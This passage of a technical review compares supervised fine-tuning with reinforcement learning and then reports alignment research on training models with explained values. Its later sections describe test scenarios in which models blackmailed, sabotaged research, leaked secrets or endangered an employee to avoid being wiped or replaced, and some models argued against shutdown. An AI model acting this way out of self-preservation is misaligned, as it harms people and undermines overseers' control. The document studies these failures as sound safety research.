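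*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in abductive reasoning, which means working out the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Doctors do this when they diagnose patients, so it is closer to expert judgement than competition mathematics is. The researchers trained copies of two small models on 2,400 problems, such as choosing the likelier cause of an event or supplying a missing fact. They trained the SFT copies on machine-written rationales for the same kinds of problem and rewarded the GRPO copies for correct answers. They then tested both sets of copies on 11 new tasks, including medical questions and debugging.

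SFT lowered both models' average scores by 0.4 points, while GRPO raised them by 5.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 3.8-point gain depends heavily on one task, solving short murder mysteries, where accuracy rose from 26.4 to 56.4 percent. Without that task, GRPO's average gain for the distilled model was about 1.1 points.

A second comparison in the same paper suggests that transfer from reinforcement learning depends on the training data. When Salimi and colleagues ran GRPO on general reasoning problems instead of abductive ones, average scores on the 11 tasks fell by 0.8 and 1.7 points. Better rewards also helped, with average gains rising to 8.2 and 7.3 points when the reward added credit for reasoning that accounted for the evidence and moved from the evidence to the explanation.

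Rewarding only correct answers had mixed effects on how the DeepSeek student reasoned. According to the language model that scored its traces, the student backtracked more often but considered slightly fewer explanations, and it became a little more likely to assume an explanation and then fit the evidence to it. A correct diagnosis gets the same reward whether the student reached it by sound reasoning or by luck, so the reward doesn't discourage fitting the evidence in this way.

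Reinforcement learning has also outperformed SFT on more specialised tasks. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts. The paper also cites a medical study in which reinforcement learning was 8 points more accurate than SFT on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions.

### Giving SFT as many solutions

Huan and colleagues used the same problems for both methods, but GRPO trains on several attempts at each problem, while most SFT datasets have one solution per problem. Hou and colleagues asked how much of SFT's disadvantage comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They also fine-tuned copies of the base model on solutions from two sources, the larger Qwen3-14B and the GRPO-trained model. The general reasoning score averages 12 tests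 in subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Training examples | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8% |
| GRPO | about 139,000 rollouts | 43.8% |
| SFT, one correct solution per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9% |
| SFT, one correct solution per problem, from the GRPO model | 14,512 | 38.7% |
| SFT, matched rollouts, from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7% |
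| SFT, matched rollouts, from the GRPO model | about 138,000 | 43.7% |
| SFT, matched rollouts, 90% GRPO model and 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4% |

With one correct solution per problem, SFT matched GRPO at mathematics but trailed it on general reasoning. Training on a mixture of 70 percent GRPO-model solutions and 30 percent Qwen3-14B solutions narrowed the gap, with a score of 40.1 percent. SFT came close to GRPO when given the same number of correct rollouts (39,623), and equalled it when given the same total number of rollouts.

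To reach that total, Hou and colleagues added 98,641 solutions that end in a wrong answer. These made up 71 percent of the SFT data, but two language models that checked samples judged the intermediate steps wholly or mostly correct in 91 and 82 percent of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones didn't help either, and gave 43.4 percent. Li and colleagues had also found that traces with wrong answers kept most of their value for training.

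More computation can't explain the improvement. Three passes through the 39,623 correct solutions used nearly as much computation as one pass through the full set, but gave worse results on general reasoning. So adding new solutions helped more than repeating old ones, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found.

The 90/10 mixture's 0.6-point lead is too small to rely on, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and the researchers trained each model only once. They also tried several mixtures, so the best one may have come out ahead by chance. With Qwen3-8B-Base, an even split did best, at 42.6 percent compared with 42.5 for GRPO.

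The original gap may also be weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. About 70 percent of the difference between GRPO and SFT on single solutions from Qwen3-14B comes from two closely related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. On the other ten tests, GRPO leads by 3 points. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10 percent, but this SFT model scored 1.1 percent. The GRPO model scored 45.7 percent. As with HaluEval, a score far below chance suggests that the marking program couldn't find the answers.

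### Why rare solution methods might matter

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include unusual ways of solving problems. The standard approach to the counting problem is inclusion–exclusion, but it can also be solved by noticing that the qualifying numbers repeat in a pattern, with six in every block of 15. Six blocks give 36 numbers up to 90, and adding 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100 gives 41. If one solution in 20 uses this method, a dataset with one solution to the problem has a 5 percent chance of including it, and a dataset with eight solutions has a 34 percent chance.

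They had a language model label the methods in each solution and ended up with 138, from modular arithmetic to the pigeonhole principle. A few methods were very common and most were rare. With one solution per problem, the GRPO model's solutions covered 101 methods, and with eight they covered 132. (Part of this increase is automatic, because a method had to appear at least 100 times to count.)

To test whether rare methods make a difference, they trained another copy of the model on solutions that used only common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this copy used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers, while the copy trained on the full range of methods used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. This shows that a model picks up rare methods from its training data and uses them in other subjects. The comparison is weaker evidence that rare methods cause the better scores, because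 the counts come from MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, where the form of the answer seems to matter a lot.

A proof about a very simple one-layer model supports their explanation. In that model, SFT mostly reinforces the most common method and gives rare ones few updates, so the model fails on new problems that need a rare one. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, and the model learns all the methods. But the proof assumes that training uses the average reward over all possible answers, while GRPO uses only the eight answers it samples. In practice, reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied.

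### Copying the gains or finding them

The solutions that let SFT match GRPO came from a model already trained with GRPO. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning, but not that it could have achieved them on its own. SFT on the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, reached only 36.7 percent, so quantity alone was not enough. A more direct test would sample the 138,000 solutions from the base model before GRPO and keep the same mix of right and wrong answers. If SFT on those also reached 43.7 percent, reinforcement learning would have added little beyond more training text.

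The headline result is less encouraging for a developer with expert solutions, because experts seldom write eight solutions to one problem and don't write like the model that will learn from them. But a laboratory that has trained one model with reinforcement learning can use SFT to transfer what it learned to other models, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on R1's output.

### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

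If imitation can only copy these gains, it matters whether reinforcement learning gave the model new abilities or only made it better at using those it already had. Yue and colleagues argued that it only improved the use of existing abilities, because base models solved more problems than their RLVR-trained versions when both had enough attempts. Their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, and the dispute it started continues.

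Besides counting solved problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model could already have written them. As training went on, pass@1 rose but pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and all left the trained model's pass@1 far below the base model's pass@256. So training had not made the models reliable even on the problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

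Lucky guesses may have inflated the base models' scores. In one of the replies that Hou and colleagues review, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that RLVR did extend the base model's ability. Yue and colleagues had checked some hard AIME problems by hand. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Six problems are too few to settle the question. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models overtook the trained ones on programming problems, which is better evidence because it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

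The training problems may have limited what the models could learn. Most of the RLVR mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested were trained on GSM8K and a set of competition problems called MATH. The base models could probably already solve many of these problems. Harder problems alone would not have helped, because a model learns nothing from a group with no correct rollout. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is why standard RLVR stops at the base model's limit, and that a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, can move that limit.

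To see how this could work, suppose a hard problem needs three separate ideas and the base model has a 1 percent chance of coming up with each. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so GRPO would almost never sample a correct rollout. But if training on easier problems first raises the chance of each idea to 50 percent, the model will solve the hard problem about once in eight attempts, which is often enough for GRPO to improve it further.

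Whether this counts as new ability depends partly on the definition. The base model had all three ideas, but nobody would ever have seen it solve the problem. In another reply that Hou and colleagues describe, Sun and colleagues similarly found that models trained with RLVR could solve tasks that required combining skills they had learned, but remained weak at tasks that needed a fundamentally different approach. In a third, Liu and colleagues report that much longer training uncovered strategies that the base model could not reach.

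*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares several explanations of what reinforcement learning adds by intervening on one base model as it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes the addition as "a few decisions the base model would not make". This fits the steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, in which choosing the right kind of step at the right time recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. An expert's judgement also consists largely of a few good decisions, so a small change to a model could still be important.

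### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Two differences between GRPO and SFT would remain even if both used the model's own solutions. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, and it draws new attempts from the model as the model improves. To measure the effect of these differences, researchers would have to hold everything else equal:

- The starting model, including any SFT it has already had. Too little or too much can make reinforcement learning fail.
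- The problems. Hou and colleagues got better general reasoning from SFT when they left out the problems that GRPO never solved, although this left fewer examples.
- The number of different solutions to each problem, and the share of them that are wrong.
- The source of the solutions. If a teacher writes them for SFT and the model writes its own for GRPO, the comparison tests the text as well as the method.
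- The feedback during training, and the number of tries during the test.
- The computation, including the cost of generating attempts and of training any model that wrote the SFT solutions.
- The effort that goes into choosing settings and deciding when to stop. Researchers should make these choices on separate problems, not on the final tests.
- The form of the answer. Both models need to know what the marking program expects, or a formatting habit will look like a failure of reasoning.
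- The measure of success. Researchers should report both pass@1 and pass@k, from several training runs.

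## Why it matters who wrote the training text

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, SFT worked much better on a GRPO-trained model's solutions than on a stronger model's. One explanation is that the training method matters less than who wrote the text. A model can learn from text it might have written itself without changing much else, but learning from another writer's text also changes habits that were working well. If that's right, expert solutions are at a disadvantage regardless of their quality.

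### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Researchers usually measure how far apart two models' answers are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the possible answers $y$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence depends on which of the two probability distributions comes first. In distillation, forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first and reverse KL puts the student's first. SFT minimises forward KL, because the average SFT loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the expert.

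Suppose experts solve the counting problem by inclusion–exclusion half of the time and by counting blocks of 15 the other half, while a model uses inclusion–exclusion 99 percent of the time. The forward KL is $0.5 \log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.01)$, or about 1.61. The reverse KL is $0.99 \log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 \log(0.01/0.5)$, or about 0.64. If the model never counted blocks, the forward KL would be infinite, but the reverse KL would only rise to 0.69. So SFT pushes the model hard to spread its probability over every method the experts use, including any that it can't carry out. Reverse KL lets it keep to one method that the teacher also uses, and mainly penalises text that the teacher would rarely write. (A student that could match its teacher perfectly would end up in the same place either way.)

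Reinforcement learning has no expert to match, so which correct answers a model learns depends on which ones it already tends to give. Suppose a model solves the problem correctly by inclusion–exclusion 30 percent of the time and by counting blocks 10 percent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75 percent inclusion–exclusion and 25 percent counting blocks. Of all the mixes that contain only correct answers, this one is closest to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.92 (new model first). The divergence would be 1.06 if the model matched experts who use both methods equally, and 2.30 if it matched an expert who only counts blocks.

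Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proved a general version of this. Under simplifying assumptions that neural networks don't fully satisfy, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model. SFT can end up arbitrarily far from the starting model, depending on who wrote the answers.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

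This distance seems to predict how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either GRPO or SFT with different settings. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT solutions for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks such as programming and common sense. Models trained with GRPO improved at the new task and lost almost nothing elsewhere, while those trained with SFT lost older abilities as they improved. The trade-off was sharpest in mathematics, and it also appeared in larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters trained with SFT.

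To look for the cause, they used a much smaller network that recognised images of digits and clothes. They retrained it to name any even digit when shown an even one and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so "4" was a correct answer for an 8. They then measured how much worse it had become at recognising clothes. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks, measured only on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. How much the network's parameters changed explained only 34 to 58 percent. When they chose correct labels as close as possible to the network's original guesses, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

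They also tested GRPO's penalty for wrong answers separately from its use of fresh attempts. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct attempts, with no penalty for wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Penalising wrong answers but taking all the text from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So training on the model's own fresh text, rather than the penalty, seems to limit forgetting. They don't know why a shift on one task should damage unrelated abilities.

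### How much forgetting is avoidable

The comparison may have made SFT look worse than it needs to be. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reported forgetting to high learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. They fine-tuned three small models on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked reasoning, such as computing a patient's stroke risk from a doctor's note. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8 percent on new calculations and 38.1 percent on general tests. At a fifth of that rate, their average on new calculations was about 2 points lower, at 53.4 percent, but their average on general tests was 31 points higher, at 69.2 percent.

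The lowest SFT learning rate in *RL's Razor* was ten times the lower of these two. But its GRPO-trained models also had similarly high learning rates and forgot little, so the learning rate can't explain the whole difference. Smaller steps probably also keep the model closer to where it started, which would fit the link between distance and forgetting. Lower rates don't always eliminate forgetting, and a rate can be too low. When Lin and colleagues taught mathematics to a model that specialised in programming, the lowest rate they tried held back its learning.

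Another approach is to find the tokens that cause forgetting. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, suspect "confident conflicts", where the model is nearly certain of one token and the training text has another. Excluding these tokens from the loss almost eliminated forgetting in a pilot experiment. Their full method keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the model's uncertainty at that point, measured by the entropy of its 20 most probable tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model gives the expert's token a probability of 5 percent and one other token 95 percent, the weight is about 0.07. If it gives 20 tokens 5 percent each, the weight is 1. Dynamic fine-tuning, which weights the loss only by the probability of the expert's token, would use 0.05 in both cases.

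They trained three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions by a large Qwen model:

| Model | General tests: before, SFT, weighted by uncertainty | Mathematics: before, SFT, weighted by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 81.1%, 76.5%, 80.1% | 68.3%, 69.4%, 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.8%, 81.6%, 83.7% | 43.8%, 66.5%, 65.5% |
| GLM4-9B | 76.6%, 70.6%, 72.7% | 34.5%, 40.1%, 39.4% |

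The weighting removed between a third and four-fifths of the loss and lowered mathematics scores by at most a point. Weighting by probability alone was less reliable. Dynamic fine-tuning and a similar method by Lin and colleagues each reduced forgetting compared with plain SFT in only one of the three models.

For a developer with expert solutions, though, the most valuable tokens may be those that contradict the model's confident predictions. In the counting problem, a model that confidently subtracts the overlap only once will predict "53 − 6". The "2" in the expert's "33 + 20 − 2·6" corrects that error, but the weighting would almost eliminate its effect on training. The method works best when the expert and the model differ in wording and the model's wording is fine.

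### Learning from another model's answers

In May 2026, researchers tested whether training a model on another model's text harms abilities unrelated to that text. They fine-tuned models on each other's answers to ordinary chat requests, then gave them 200 problems from each of four tests. Most models kept their scores on general knowledge and following instructions, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, which needs long reasoning. Weak teachers can't fully explain the decline, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger.

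The damage was shallow, since a little further training on chat answers the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its performance, even though those answers were unrelated to the tests. The researchers think the students had picked up the teacher's way of reasoning but couldn't use it well. For example, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual format after training on answers from a small Llama model. Their performance improved quickly when their solutions began with some of the original Qwen's text.

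Two further results count against the idea that improbable text is harmful in itself. Training on the teacher's lists of three-digit numbers damaged the student much less than training on the teacher's chat answers, although the student assigned the lists lower probability. Models trained on answers they had written themselves in the voice of a pirate also lost little of their mathematical ability. Improbable tokens may do serious harm only when they change how a model reasons.

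These findings seem to conflict with the success of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but those models saw hundreds of thousands of long solutions, enough to learn a new way of reasoning and become good at it. A few chat answers may disrupt a model's existing way of reasoning without teaching it a new one. The dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw during training would fit this explanation.

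Training a model on its own text can also make it worse. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own chat answers. This should have left the model unchanged, but it got worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate. According to the researchers, each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average by chance, so after a few updates the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the text, and the errors build up. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new answers as it goes.

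### Keeping the teacher but using the student's text

A developer can also have the student model write the training text, with guidance from an expert or a stronger model. An early example is STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model attempts each problem, and the developer keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. If an attempt fails, the developer gives the model the correct answer as a hint and has it generate an explanation. If the explanation leads to that answer, the developer adds it to the training data without the hint, as though the model had solved the problem alone. The developer then trains the model on the collected solutions and explanations and repeats the cycle.

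Explaining a known answer lets the model learn from problems it can't solve, but also encourages it to reason backwards from the answer. This may be why STaR did badly in the tests by Mendes and colleagues. Another weakness, noted by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, is that STaR gives every token in a successful solution the same credit and learns nothing from a failed one.

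On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues developed for language models in a 2024 paper, gives feedback on every token. The student writes a solution $y$, and the teacher works out what it would have written next at each point. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

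where $y_{<t}$ is the student's text so far and $D$ can be forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture. Thinking Machines used reverse KL. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the token gets a penalty of $\log(0.5/0.01)$, or about 3.9.

In one example, a question asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher mainly penalizes the words that begin the wrong line of thought. It barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from what the student has already written.

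This detailed feedback greatly reduces the computation needed for training. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that reinforcement learning raised a student's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. In Thinking Machines' experiment, a student went from 60 to 70 percent with 9 to 30 times less computation than they estimate further SFT would have needed. The lower figure applies if the teacher's solutions already exist. They also used the method to transfer what one model had learned from reinforcement learning to a copy of its base model, with 50 to 100 times less computation than the original training. That comparison excludes the computation needed to produce the teacher, so the saving applies only to copying a skill that some model already has.

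A student model still inherits its teacher's limits when it writes the training text itself. SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, tried on-policy distillation from a small model that scored 51.3 percent on AIME 2024 to a student that scored 56.7 percent. The student's score fell to about 50 percent.

On-policy distillation also requires the student to write somewhat like the teacher from the start, because the teacher can't reinforce a method the student never uses. Thinking Machines therefore began with ordinary SFT on 400,000 solutions from another model, then used on-policy distillation to select among the habits the student had learned from them.

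### When a model teaches itself

Human experts can't supply a probability for every token, and the strongest models have no stronger teacher to learn from. In early 2026, three groups proposed using the same model as student and teacher, but giving the teacher extra information. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the teacher's prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The student writes a solution, the teacher only calculates probabilities for each token of it, and the student trains to match them. By contrast, when Mendes and colleagues had a model rewrite olympiad solutions, the copy given the expert's solution did the writing.

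*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to expert demonstrations. When Qwen2.5-7B was given a demonstration of the right way to use a software tool for a request, its success rate on that request rose from 42 to 100 percent. The rise is unsurprising because the demonstration contained the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the model's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The model given demonstrations also stayed closer to the original (a KL divergence of 0.68) than a model fine-tuned on them did (1.26).

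They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as which countries needed international aid, the self-distilled model scored 98 percent and the SFT model 80 percent, while the original model got none right. In another experiment, they trained the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers without reasoning. SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent and shortened its responses by almost a third. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7 percent and kept most of the original response length, so a developer may be able to use experts' bare answers without teaching a model to stop reasoning.

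The method took about four times as long as SFT, and it depends on how well the model understands a demonstration. On science questions, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers also struggled to use it to turn an ordinary model into one that writes out its reasoning.

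In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues later re-tested the other two versions and got much less favourable results. One was the method of Zhao and colleagues. The other came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), by Hübotter and colleagues, in which the teacher sees one of the student's successful attempts and any error messages. Hübotter and colleagues had tested their method on programming by reusing the training problems with extra checks. On new problems, GRPO raised the scores of three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while self-distillation lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9. Self-distillation on one of four sciences also lowered models' scores in other subjects by 7 to 17 points on average, while GRPO caused no such loss.

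In Zhao and colleagues' method, the expert's reference solution made little difference to the teacher's probabilities. The teacher had its reasoning mode switched on and the student didn't. Most of the gain came from the student picking up that mode's habits, and very little came from the expert's solution. Such habits can't explain the results on natural disasters, because they couldn't have supplied facts the model had never seen.

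The re-test also counts against the idea that the source of the text matters most, because these students trained on their own text and still lost abilities. Adhinarta and colleagues proved that with an ideal teacher, one that only makes the student's own correct answers more probable, reinforcement learning, SFT on the teacher's answers and on-policy distillation all initially move the parameters in the same direction. Real teachers are not ideal, and in the Qwen3 models self-distillation often moved the parameters away from the direction that would have improved performance on new problems. Training on a student's own text therefore helps only if the feedback on that text is good.

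### Whether this is still imitation

In STaR, the expert supplies only an answer, so there is no expert reasoning to imitate. On-policy distillation is still imitation, as DAgger is. The student learns to do what the teacher would do next, but in situations produced by the student's own earlier outputs. The loss does not reward the student for being right when the teacher is wrong.

Self-distillation from a demonstration imitates the expert less directly, because the student copies the model's own interpretation of what the expert did. If the model understands the expert's method when it reads the demonstration, training can teach it to use that method without a prompt. Otherwise the method is lost, however clearly the expert wrote it down. Plain SFT, by contrast, forces the model to give some probability to everything the expert wrote. This disturbs useful habits, but it can also introduce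 a method that the model would never have tried.

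## Fine-tuning on explained ethical judgements

A program can check a numerical answer, but not whether it was right to break a promise to a friend. Thoughtful people disagree about many such cases, and a model in use will face situations that nobody wrote an example for. Some developers therefore train models on the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct itself, hoping that the reasons will guide the model in new cases. The best-known evidence that this works comes from the American AI company Anthropic. Most of it concerns whether an AI should commit blackmail, a question that few people would find difficult.

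### Teaching a model why not to blackmail

In a scenario simulated by Anthropic, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the emails that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. The original study, *Agentic misalignment*, found no sign of such behaviour in real use.

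*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of the first article, describes an attempt to fix this. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the harmful action in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They attribute this behavior to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model had to act alone with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. It also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

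To reduce harmful choices, they first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas that closely resembled those in the test, had the model respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing harmful. SFT on these responses, which totaled 30 million tokens, reduced the rate of harmful choices only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instruction before training. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics and values. Training on a similar number of tokens from them reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and training on 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

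Training on three million tokens of the "difficult advice" dataset matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. In each conversation, a user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the grid automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The reply explains what the answer depends on but leaves the number to the people who run the grid. The model trained on these conversations also got the best overall score on a broader automated test of conduct.

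The data pipeline relied on Claude and on Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how Claude should think and behave:

1. The researchers split the constitution into smaller sections.
2. A model invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and improves it.
5. A model answers it, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
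6. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Skipping step 4 raised the rate of harmful choices to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping step 6 raised it to 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text with no conversations to imitate, such as made-up blog posts about the constitution and short stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories narrate a character's thoughts during ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the mixture didn't target blackmail. The researchers aren't sure what made the stories work, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have a similar effect.

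Reinforcement learning did not undo these gains. The researchers applied it to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents. According to Anthropic, the versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged cheating.

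### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions", but their experiments don't isolate the reasons. The responses that only reduced the rate to 15 percent also contained some reasons. In a published example, the model declines to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". The model also acts differently in the better responses. The most effective instruction told it to object openly to unjust rules and leave the final decision to people, and in the example it plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The trained model may have learned that it can raise objections instead of resorting to sabotage or staying silent.

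The 19 percent result also counts against their conclusion. Before the final rewrite, the dataset already consisted of advice, which normally comes with reasons, yet training on it barely helped. So including reasons in an answer isn't enough. The improvement came from the rewrite, which could change the advice, tone and values as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would compare answers that give identical advice with and without reasons.

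de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran some small tests of this kind. In the simplest, they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers with the result in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. After training on examples alone, it did so 10.3 percent of the time. When each training answer also began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5 percent. But an irrelevant sentence ("This is one question from a larger set of problems") gave 62.5 percent. They can't explain this, and other irrelevant sentences helped less. Still, it suggests that some of the benefit of adding a reason may have nothing to do with what the reason says.

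In a second test, closer to ethics, GPT-4.1 answered everyday questions involving animals, such as how to deal with pests. One set of answers explained the ethical reasons for its practical recommendations, and another kept the recommendations but gave practical reasons instead. Models trained on the first set showed more concern for animals when answering new questions. A judge model scored only what the trained models wrote, so part of the difference may be vocabulary. When the training answers explained why a model's continued operation was worth preserving, the same technique taught the model to argue against being shut down. Explaining a value seems to help a model learn it, whether or not the value is good.

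Anthropic's result may not carry over to essays by philosophers or other human experts, which would lack two advantages of the experiment's training data. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the advice it was later trained on, so the text was close to what it would have written anyway. It also had guidance from the constitution when it wrote the answers but not when it trained on them, which resembles self-distillation.

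Declining to blackmail someone is also a weak test of judgement. In a typical response before training, the model describes its plan as an "ethical gray area" that could count as blackmail, then goes ahead with it. After training on the advice, it considers five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepts being wiped. The model could already identify the problem before training, so training probably changed how it acted more than its ability to identify the problem.

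A low score on a staged test can be misleading in other ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the scenarios. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations less like those scenarios. In the original study, models also behaved better when they said they were being tested. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before the scenarios were public. These models couldn't have read about the test, but they could still have suspected that they were being tested.

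### One set of examples, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the examples the same and changing the explanation. They wrote two model specs, which are developers' written accounts of how their models should behave. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but the first based them on valuing affordable things and the second on valuing American things. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents discussing the first spec and another on documents discussing the second, then gave both copies identical SFT on conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

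The examples fit either value, so the documents must have determined which one the model learned. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

For a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about this spec and then on simple conversations that follow it. The tests put each model in charge of a company's email and gave it a chance to avoid replacement by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Harmful choices fell from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. Training on only the documents or only the conversations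 gave much worse results.

They also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules to match the length of the explained version. Both additions reduced harmful choices. With only the rules, Qwen2.5 misused its safety rules to justify harm 20 percent of the time, for example by arguing that its deletion was the kind of irreversible action it was required to prevent. Detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent and explanations to 2 percent. This is better evidence for the value of reasons than Anthropic's own experiments provide, because the rules and the amount of training text were the same.

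Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to reproduce both main results. The cheese result was inconsistent. They tested six models with both explanations. In six of the 12 cases, the documents clearly had more effect when the cheese conversations followed, and in one they had marginally more. In three models, documents about American values produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them, so the documents were changing the models' opinions directly.

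The result on agents held up better. In their own training runs, Qwen2.5 made harmful choices 6 percent of the time with the documents and 44 percent without them. But when they replaced 2 percent of the conversations with ones that contradicted the spec, the rate with the documents rose to 31 percent. When they replaced 20 percent, the rate was as high as before any of this training.

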